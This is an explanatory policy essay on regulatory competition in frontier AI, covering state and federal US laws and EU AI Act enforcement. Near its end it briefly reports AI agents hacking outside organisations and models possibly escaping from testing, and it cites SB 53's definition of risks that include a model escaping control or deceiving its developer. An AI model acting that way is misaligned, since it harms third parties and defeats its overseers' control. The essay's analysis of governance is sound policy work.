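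A small jurisdiction can still choose the right rule, as it does in the last row, where it counts a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the cost. Jurisdictions choose badly when those two shares differ. Excessive strictness can do as much damage as laxity. If the importing country bore only a hundredth of the cost, it would choose 9.09, and everyone together would again be left with 83.

Competition for firms adds to these effects. Suppose a jurisdiction gets all the benefit and bears all the cost, but each unit of strictness also drives away business that pays it 20 in tax. Another jurisdiction collects that tax, so nothing is lost overall, but the first jurisdiction counts the lost tax as a cost. It solves 100 − 10*s* = 10*s* + 20 and chooses 4. If it paid that business a subsidy of 20 instead, it would save the subsidy when the business left, and would choose 6.

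Revesz distinguished competition from spillovers because they need different remedies. A spillover is remedied by limiting what crosses the border, and a rule aimed at something else can make it worse. From 1970 the Clean Air Act limited pollution in the air of each area, and a state could meet those limits by letting its factories build taller chimneys, which sent the smoke to its neighbours. The number of chimneys in the United States more than 500 feet high rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985. Later regulations on chimney height reduced the problem.

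A government could make a similar mistake with AI by testing only the models that developers release in its own country, because a developer could then avoid the tests by releasing a dangerous model abroad. Revesz recommends limiting the export of pollution while leaving each government free to choose its own level at home. That would be hard to do with AI risk, because the same model can do harm both at home and abroad, and its users can be in one country and their victims in another.

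### Training rules, sales rules and forum shopping

Suppose one developer deals with both the lax and the strict jurisdiction in the example. The rule it faces is 0.91 if it can choose which jurisdiction governs it, and 6.67 if it has to obey both, because the stricter rule then binds. Choosing a regulator in this way is called forum shopping. It can do damage even without a race between regulators, because one lax jurisdiction is enough if every developer can use it.

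Forum shopping is easiest when a firm can change regulators without moving anything else. A company can incorporate in Delaware and keep its offices in Ohio. Winter defended this system by arguing that investors would punish managers who chose bad law, since the share price would fall and someone might take the company over. That might protect shareholders, but it doesn't help strangers whom an AI model might harm, because their losses don't reduce the developer's share price unless a court or a regulator makes the developer pay.

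Whether a developer can choose its regulator depends largely on which activity the rule covers. A developer can avoid a rule on training by training the model in another jurisdiction. A rule on sales applies to everyone who sells in that market, wherever they trained the model, so avoiding it means giving up those customers.

Sales rules cause what the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect, in which strict rules spread from a large, rich market to others. Swire describes three ways this can happen. Firms that already meet the strict rule for their exports have less reason to oppose it at home. Firms inside the strict market may support tough rules because they find them easier to meet than outsiders do. And once one firm has met the rule at a reasonable cost, others can't claim that it is impossible.

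Vogel's main example was cars. The 1970 Clean Air Act allowed California to set stricter emissions standards than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and let California go further, and in 1994 twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced they would follow the new Californian rules. Emissions standards also spread internationally. Reason's *Regulatory Races* reports a finding by Eri Saikawa, an environmental scientist, that 65 countries, 34 of them developing, had chosen to regulate car emissions.

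In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford argued that companies often follow EU rules worldwide without any other government requiring it. She gave five conditions for this. The market must be large, its regulators must be competent, and they must want strict rules. The rules must protect something that, unlike capital, can't easily move away, such as consumers. And it must be cheaper or easier for a company to sell one version of its product everywhere than to make a separate one for Europe.

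Swire's main reservation was that this works for products but not for processes. California can keep out a dirty car, but it struggles to do anything about a clean car from a dirty factory in Nevada. It would have to monitor pollution in another state, and in 1996 Swire expected courts to strike down a tariff or ban as disguised protectionism. The law has since moved somewhat, though the monitoring problem remains. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states.

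AI safety involves both products and processes. Before allowing a chatbot to be sold, a government can test whether it helps people make weapons, which is a feature of the product. Whether the developer protects the model from theft, or trains it in a way that teaches it to deceive, is a matter of process. The EU's AI Act covers process by attaching its duties to the sale. A developer that puts one of the most powerful models on the European market must assess and reduce its risks, wherever it trained the model. That makes the duty harder to escape, but European officials still have to find out what happened in a laboratory in California.

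Sales rules have other gaps. Swire pointed out that the California effect weakens when customers can buy the product somewhere else, and anyone can download an openly published model from another country. A developer can also block users in Europe or sell them a more restricted version. Bradford's last condition holds for precautions built into training, because developers are unlikely to pay for two training runs. It holds much less for filters, which developers can switch on country by country. Sales rules also don't cover a developer's most capable model if the developer keeps it for its own research.

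### Evidence from environmental enforcement

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They concluded that a race occurs only if firms move in response to regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that these two conditions rarely hold together. Politics within each jurisdiction more often produces different rules, and when rules do converge, it is usually because governments copied each other or agreed to harmonise.

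*The Race to the Middle* (2025) gives reasons why American states might converge on mainstream rules instead of racing toward stricter or looser ones. Companies ask for rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with ordinary rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention.

Environmental enforcement is a good place to look for competition between regulators, because states do much of the work of enforcing federal law and can compete by enforcing it leniently. If they are racing to the bottom, a state should relax its enforcement when it is stricter than its competitors, but shouldn't tighten it when it is laxer.

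Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly adjusted their enforcement in response to the states they competed with for investment. But they adjusted it both up and down, which was as consistent with a race to the top as with a race to the bottom.

Other researchers got different results. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the asymmetric pattern in the enforcement of surface mining rules. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) found nearly the opposite using what manufacturers spent to control pollution. States reacted to changes in states that started out stricter than they were, but not to changes in laxer ones.

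One possible explanation was that only vulnerable states race, which averages across all states would hide. Konisky's *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007) tests this by looking at states with small economies, slow growth, mobile industries or a lot of polluting industry. Only economic size made any difference, and the evidence for that was modest. In several cases, only the states expected to be least vulnerable reacted to their competitors.

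More recent evidence is worse for the optimists. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of state enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules and found the asymmetric pattern. For mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. The pattern can appear in laws as well as in enforcement. Many states have forbidden their environmental agencies to be stricter than federal law requires, and Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped spread these laws.

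The later study undermines the claim that states' reactions to each other are harmless on the whole, but it doesn't establish that the race happens everywhere. Although it covers a longer period, it looks at a different set of laws, which excludes those on water and hazardous waste. All of these studies also measure how governments behave, and a government may relax its rules to keep a company that was never going to leave.

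### Evidence from bank examiners

It is hard to tell whether a regulator is lenient or just regulates safer firms, particularly if firms choose their regulator. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by studying American banks that are inspected by two regulators. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank's overall soundness. Because the turns follow a set schedule, federal examiners shouldn't systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010.

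Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, larger capital buffers and lower profits. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that federal examiners were making banks acknowledge their problems. Some banks began cleaning up their accounts as a federal visit approached, so the true gap in strictness may be larger than the gap in ratings.

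State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was doing badly, and local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else. A second explanation is that they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for a third, corruption, including examiners going easy on banks that might later hire them.

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay the government's emergency loans after the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker, because the rotation shows only that state examiners are more lenient, not that their leniency made the banks fail. A 2013 draft said that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, while the published abstract says only that it "may" do so.

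Before 1994, federal and state examiners inspected a bank in the same period, and supervision was stricter than it was after they started taking turns. Taking turns gives the bank time away from the stricter examiner and a chance to regain its old rating, whereas the stricter examiner can act every time if both inspect. A government that wanted several bodies to examine frontier developers would therefore do better to have them work at the same time, even though the developers would complain about duplication.

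### Evidence from rivers

Banking shows what happens when a regulator cares about local firms. Rivers show what happens when it doesn't care about the people next door.

In the United States, the federal government can authorise states to run water pollution programmes themselves. Hilary Sigman found in 2005 that water quality was 4% worse downstream of states that had this authority, at a cost of about $17 million a year to the people there. She compared each monitoring station with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between places. But state borders didn't move, so she couldn't measure the effect of moving one.

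The number of counties in Brazil grew from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 as districts split off to form their own. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) matches the resulting border changes to 5,989 measurements of water quality. Counties can't rewrite national environmental law, but they can decide where people build and whom to fine. A mayor who cares only about local voters has an incentive to be strict where the river enters the county and relaxed where it leaves, since sewage released there flows into the next county.

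This is largely what they found. As a river approached the border where it left a county, pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% per kilometre, and faster near the border. Each additional border crossing added about 3%. In a typical case, splitting a county put one new border downstream of a monitoring station, so the river left the county 3 kilometres past the station instead of 6. The extra crossing and the shorter distance together raised pollution at the station by about 9%, even though the new counties together had more money to spend than the old one.

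Counties that wanted to split may have differed from the rest, but Lipscomb and Mobarak got similar results when they accounted for the decision to split and used only differences in how far the borders moved. They also found no strong border pattern in pollution from soil erosion, which a mayor can't easily direct to one end of the county. Satellite images showed night-time lights growing slightly faster along the downstream stretches, which suggests that counties allowed more building there.

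Brazil has since set up committees in which upstream and downstream counties can bargain. Pollution rose by 2.1% for each kilometre closer to the border in places without a committee, compared with 0.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero, in places with one. This is encouraging, but only 339 of the measurements came from places with a committee, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Lipscomb and Mobarak call the result only suggestive.

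### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Most of the assumptions that make competition between regulators efficient fail for frontier AI. Harm crosses borders, officials can't measure the risks they must weigh, and the industry is far from perfectly competitive. Revesz's work suggests that a firm with enough market power can extract rules that are too lax, while a state with enough can impose rules that are too strict. Frontier AI has a few very large developers and a few very large markets, so both distortions are likely. Overly lax rules are more likely where developers have their headquarters.

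It is less clear whether developers can credibly threaten to move. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) argues that they might move development to countries with weaker rules when safety audits become too burdensome, but gives no example of a developer that has done so. Data centres and research teams are difficult to move. A developer can more easily rent computing power abroad for its next training run, or launch its next product in another country first. Even these partial moves may be enough to worry a government.

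Konisky, drawing on earlier work by Kathryn Harrison, adds that the force of a company's threat to leave depends on how much its departure would hurt and what politicians would lose by giving in. California has a large, varied economy and voters who worry about AI, and it passed a frontier AI law even though several leading developers are based there. New York passed one too. A small country hoping to attract its first big AI laboratory is in a much weaker position. Konisky's modest finding about small economies suggests that such countries are the first place to look for lax rules.

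The river studies apply only partly to AI. A river carries pollution to particular neighbours, who know where it came from and can ask for a seat on a committee. A dangerous model could harm people in any country, including the one that allowed it, so it is harder to work out who should bargain with whom. But a government exposed to the danger has some reason to be careful, and a large country has more reason than a small one. If a large country counted a quarter of the benefit in the example and bore half the cost, it would choose a rule of 3.33, which is still too weak but much stronger than the 0.91 chosen by a small state that bears the whole cost.

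The banking evidence probably matters most, because its main condition, that the regulator cares about the local economy, clearly holds wherever a developer is a major employer or taxpayer. Leniency would also be harder to detect in AI regulation. Bank examiners rate thousands of banks on a common scale, so researchers could compare their ratings, while AI regulators oversee only a few developers and have no settled scale.

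In frontier AI, governments cannot count on a strict national examiner to make up for a lenient local one. Federal bank examiners could be strict with a struggling bank in Ohio because Ohio's unemployment was not mainly their concern. The American government is in roughly the same position as the state examiner, because its economy gets much of the profit from the leading AI developers while much of the risk falls on people abroad.

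## Overlapping state and national rules in the United States

The United States has no national law written specifically for frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a state law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California and New York can't block a release for being dangerous. The national government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, without publishing rules for doing so.

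| Governing body | What it can do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Collect risk summaries and incident reports, sue for penalties | Law in force since January 2026 |
| New York | The same, and write further rules | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Require independent evaluation | Law enacted |
| CAISI | Test models before release, if the developer agrees | Agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
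| US Commerce Department | Restrict access to models through export controls | Used in June 2026, then rescinded |
| Congress | Set national rules and displace state laws | No law passed |

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must:

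- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, summarising the catastrophic risks they assessed
- send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

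A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This high threshold limits what developers have to report. If a model broke into another company's computers, that would usually not be a critical safety incident unless it caused injury or catastrophic damage, or the model had deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

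New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stronger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares both versions with California's SB 53.

| | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
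|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting most critical incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
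| Compulsory disclosure statement and fee | No | Yes | No |

The final texts of the New York and California laws are very close. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws identical. The wording differs slightly. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle ten topics, while California's law only requires them to describe how they approach the same ten.

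New York's and California's laws differ more in their regulators than in the duties they place on developers. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can write further rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. Under New York's law, a developer also needs the office's agreement to report its internal risks on a schedule other than every three months, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule.

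When New York retreated, it mostly copied California's rules instead of undercutting them, and it kept a shorter deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations. This is closer to the race to the middle, in which states converge on rules that companies already know, than to a race to the bottom. Illinois then went further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, notes that the Illinois law makes third-party evaluation compulsory, a requirement that legislators in both California and New York had considered and dropped.

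### Enforcement so far

New York can't enforce its law until January. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta has been investigating OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

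On 15 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that he accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

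Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than anything in SB 53, so the case isn't clearly a test of the new law, although SB 53 does forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The older claim may be more powerful, because a court can order a company to stop a public nuisance, while SB 53 only fines a developer that breaks its own safety framework.

### Do the state laws give competitors a common minimum?

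One argument for state laws is that they stop developers from gaining an advantage by being less careful than their rivals. If that were true, the laws would directly address the problem in the developers' game.

SB 53 sets a minimum for disclosure but not for safety. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking the promises it makes there. Suppose developer A promises never to release a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, while developer B promises only to take such help into account. If both release such a model, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't, so the law makes a firm promise riskier than a vague one.

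Critics object that Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 but kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. One fairly innocent reason to do this is that a company may want to experiment with its own policy without making every sentence legally binding. But wherever the voluntary policy is stricter, California can't fine Anthropic simply for failing to follow it, and those stricter promises are the ones a nervous competitor would most want the state to enforce. The law's ban on misleading statements helps a little, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in its voluntary policies, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

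The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If releasing a model early were worth $50 million, a developer certain to be caught would lose money only if it committed more than 50 separate violations.

The laws do more to make developers' commitments public. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so rivals can see whether it has weakened a commitment. This could build the trust that Askell and colleagues consider important, though trust does little to restrain a developer that would race anyway.

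Wu (2025) argues that industry self-governance explains why regulation is fragmenting in both the United States and China. Self-governance clearly shaped the American state laws, which rely on developers' own frameworks. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS finds that modest bills resembling industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. But copying the industry made the laws of California and New York more alike. The states and Washington seem to have split for a simpler reason, which is that their leaders disagree about whether to regulate.

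### Do the state laws conflict?

It is hard to find duties in the laws of California and New York that a developer can't obey together, though the main argument against state laws is that a patchwork of them burdens developers with conflicting duties. A developer can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. It can file New York's disclosure statement without breaking any Californian rule, and neither state forbids the independent evaluation that Illinois requires. Cooley advises companies that a single compliance programme for California and New York is feasible if it allows for the differences.

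Developers currently face duplicate requirements. These are also a burden, and would be especially so if thirty states eventually required their own reports while a company's engineers were trying to contain an incident. The California and New York laws both include a partial remedy. If the state's regulator decides that a national reporting rule is at least as strict as its own, a developer can follow the national rule instead, although New York still requires a copy of each report. To keep rules more uniform within California, SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025.

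Real conflicts could still arise if New York's office writes rules that diverge from California's, or if one state requires developers to publish a finding that another wants kept secret. The existing laws reduce this risk by letting developers redact documents for security reasons. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. For frontier safety, the complaint is mostly a prediction, though it may be more persuasive about the hundreds of state AI bills on other subjects.

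### How the national government tried to stop state laws

President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the money included part of a $42.5 billion programme to extend broadband access.

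An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration's order depended on court rulings and on states' fear of losing funds. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal efforts to override state laws. By June the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts, and California and New York had kept their laws.

The administration had more success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill similar to SB 53 but with added child protection plans, and a Utah House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter alone may not have decided the matter, but Republican legislators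 in Utah had more reason to listen to a Republican president than Democrats in California did. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on this didn't obviously hurt him with Republican voters.

### A voluntary framework and a compulsory withdrawal

The administration's view of the most capable models changed after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order also directs security agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models it covers (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

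The order says it creates no compulsory licence. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created one anyway, because he would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used an existing power to issue an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they were inside the United States. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Anthropic had to remove public access to both models. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

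On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Several analysts concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. They reasoned that a developer has little real freedom to refuse a voluntary review if the government can remove its model from the market by other means. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument in June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Lawfare described a "de facto" licensing system in October. These organisations agree on this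 point despite disagreeing about much of AI policy.

They are right about the government's leverage, but "licensing" suggests a more orderly process than what happened. A company that applies for a licence usually knows the criteria, gets a decision by some date and can appeal. Anthropic had to withdraw its models after releasing them. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators then complained of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones could disappear without notice.

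This unpredictability weakens the effect on racing. If the government is as likely to restrict a careful developer as a racing one, developers have as much reason to race as before. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was using the controls to punish Anthropic for a dispute over military uses of its models. Even if the critic is wrong, developers who share this suspicion will conclude that good relations with the White House protect them better than safety work does.

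It also complicates the argument against a patchwork of state rules, because the most disruptive intervention developers faced in 2026 probably came from the national government, which had warned that state rules would hold the industry back.

### Floor or ceiling

Congress could settle how state and national rules relate through preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. If the national law sets a floor, it displaces only weaker state laws, so states may be stricter. If it sets a ceiling, it displaces stricter state laws too.

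Suppose a developer operates in both California and New York, and California's rule has a strictness of 4 while New York's has a strictness of 6. The table shows the rule the developer would have to meet if Congress passed national standards of different strengths.

| National standard | With a floor | With a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None, but states may not regulate | Not applicable | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
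| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the national standard is stricter than any state's, it makes no immediate difference whether it is a floor or a ceiling. The choice matters a lot if the national standard is weak, and it matters most if there is no national standard. This explains why people who don't trust Congress to write a strong law tend to want a floor.

If new models created a danger that Congress hadn't foreseen, states could respond under a federal floor but would have to wait for Congress under a ceiling. Congress can reduce this problem by making the ceiling expire or by limiting it to some subjects. A common compromise is to let states regulate how people use AI but not how developers build it. States can then still regulate AI in hiring or chatbots for children, but they lose most of their power over frontier risks.

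Spillovers between states give a reason for both a national floor and a national ceiling. A floor would correct any lax rules in states that host developers, while only a ceiling would correct overly strict rules in states that don't. There is little evidence so far that enacted laws are too strict. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's more demanding predecessor to SB 53, in 2024, and New York removed its law's ban on unreasonably risky releases before the law took effect. The case for a ceiling therefore rests more on possible future laws than on existing ones.

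The administration wants a light national standard that displaces both existing and future state laws. OpenAI also wants national rules to replace state laws on the same risks, but only once the national rules are in place. Amodei opposes broad preemption. In a 2025 article for the *New York Times*, he argued that stopping the states without a national plan would leave nobody able to act. His position is compatible with wanting one strong national standard, and he has proposed mandatory third-party testing.

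State politicians of both parties have defended their own authority. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. They warned that the technology industry would use the freeze in court to challenge other state measures. The legislators have an interest in keeping their powers, but their warning is plausible, because a company facing a state lawsuit has a strong reason to argue that the freeze covers it.

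### The bills in Congress

In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws that would have put almost no national rules in their place. Later proposals offered national rules in exchange for limits on state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, admit licensed auditors every six months and pay up to $1 million per violation for each day of noncompliance. A 90-day violation could have cost $90 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted it as a single violation. A safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according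 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The same two representatives have introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. This would give the government a clear legal basis for the kind of emergency action it improvised in June, and would set a test it had to meet before acting.

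As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan has been rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to the changes. Changing the bill's most important provision for the states may therefore have lost it its main Republican supporter.

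The Senate had its own bipartisan talks, involving the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that negotiators wanted to override state laws, but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. But Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had reported a few days earlier that the negotiators were already arguing over how far to go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

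Cruz also blocked another bill that day (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make government review of models compulsory. He used unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Even if each of 100 senators independently had a 99% chance of letting a bill through, it would pass only about 37% of the time. Cruz's objection is therefore weak evidence of whether Warner's bill could win an ordinary vote.

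### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that this will make Congress much less likely to preempt state AI laws, because Democratic proposals generally treat national rules as a minimum that states can exceed. But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which would require at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if everyone voted.

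A national ceiling will be hard to get through Congress, and Trump may well veto a national floor. His administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and in September he preferred a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether national rules should displace state ones.

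If Congress passes nothing, existing state laws will stay in force and states will probably pass more. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won the attorney general's office in five more states. Each new state law would give developers another set of reports to file and another official who could sue them, which should make them more willing to support a national standard, even a fairly strict one. Supporters of state laws can therefore wait for better terms, but until Congress acts, no American law would set a minimum level of safety that every frontier developer must meet.

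## Central and national enforcement in the European Union

The European Union has one binding law, the AI Act, for every frontier developer that sells in its market, while Congress has failed to agree on one for the United States. The Act divides enforcement between Brussels and the member states based on a distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that contains one, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

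The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one member from each country, advises both and tries to keep national practice consistent, but it can't overrule either. The current text of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

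### One model's path through the system

Suppose an American developer is training a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developer | Tells the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will |
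| Classification | Commission | Lists the model as a systemic risk unless the developer shows that it isn't one |
| Before release | Developer | Appoints a representative in the EU, tests the model, reduces the risks and protects the model from theft |
| After release | Developer | Reports serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities |
| Warning | Scientific panel, national authority or a company that builds on the model | Asks the AI Office or the Commission to look into a problem |
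| Inquiry | Commission and AI Office | Request documents and, after consulting the Board, test the model themselves |
| Correction | Commission | Tells the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Penalty | Commission | Fines the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Appeal | EU Court of Justice | Cancels, reduces or increases the fine |

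Nobody has to approve a model before its release, so the Commission will usually use its strongest powers only afterwards, though these still go well beyond California's. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If releasing a model early were worth €50 million to that developer, a chance of just over 8% of receiving the maximum fine would make the expected fine larger than the gain.

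The panel, a national authority or a business customer can each prompt an inquiry, and then only the Commission has to decide to act, so few bodies can veto enforcement. This arrangement is well suited to catching a racing developer, but every warning goes to the AI Office. If the office ignores one, no national authority can enforce the rules on models in its place.

The developer's European representative is an unusual extra check because it must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. Since the developer appoints the representative, such resignations will probably be rare.

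### The first months of enforcement

The duties on model developers began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate developers, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to the Commission, the AI Office spent the year in between collecting information from developers and discussing how they could improve their safety practices.

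The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found the office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

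In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a harder case, in which the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The article said it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

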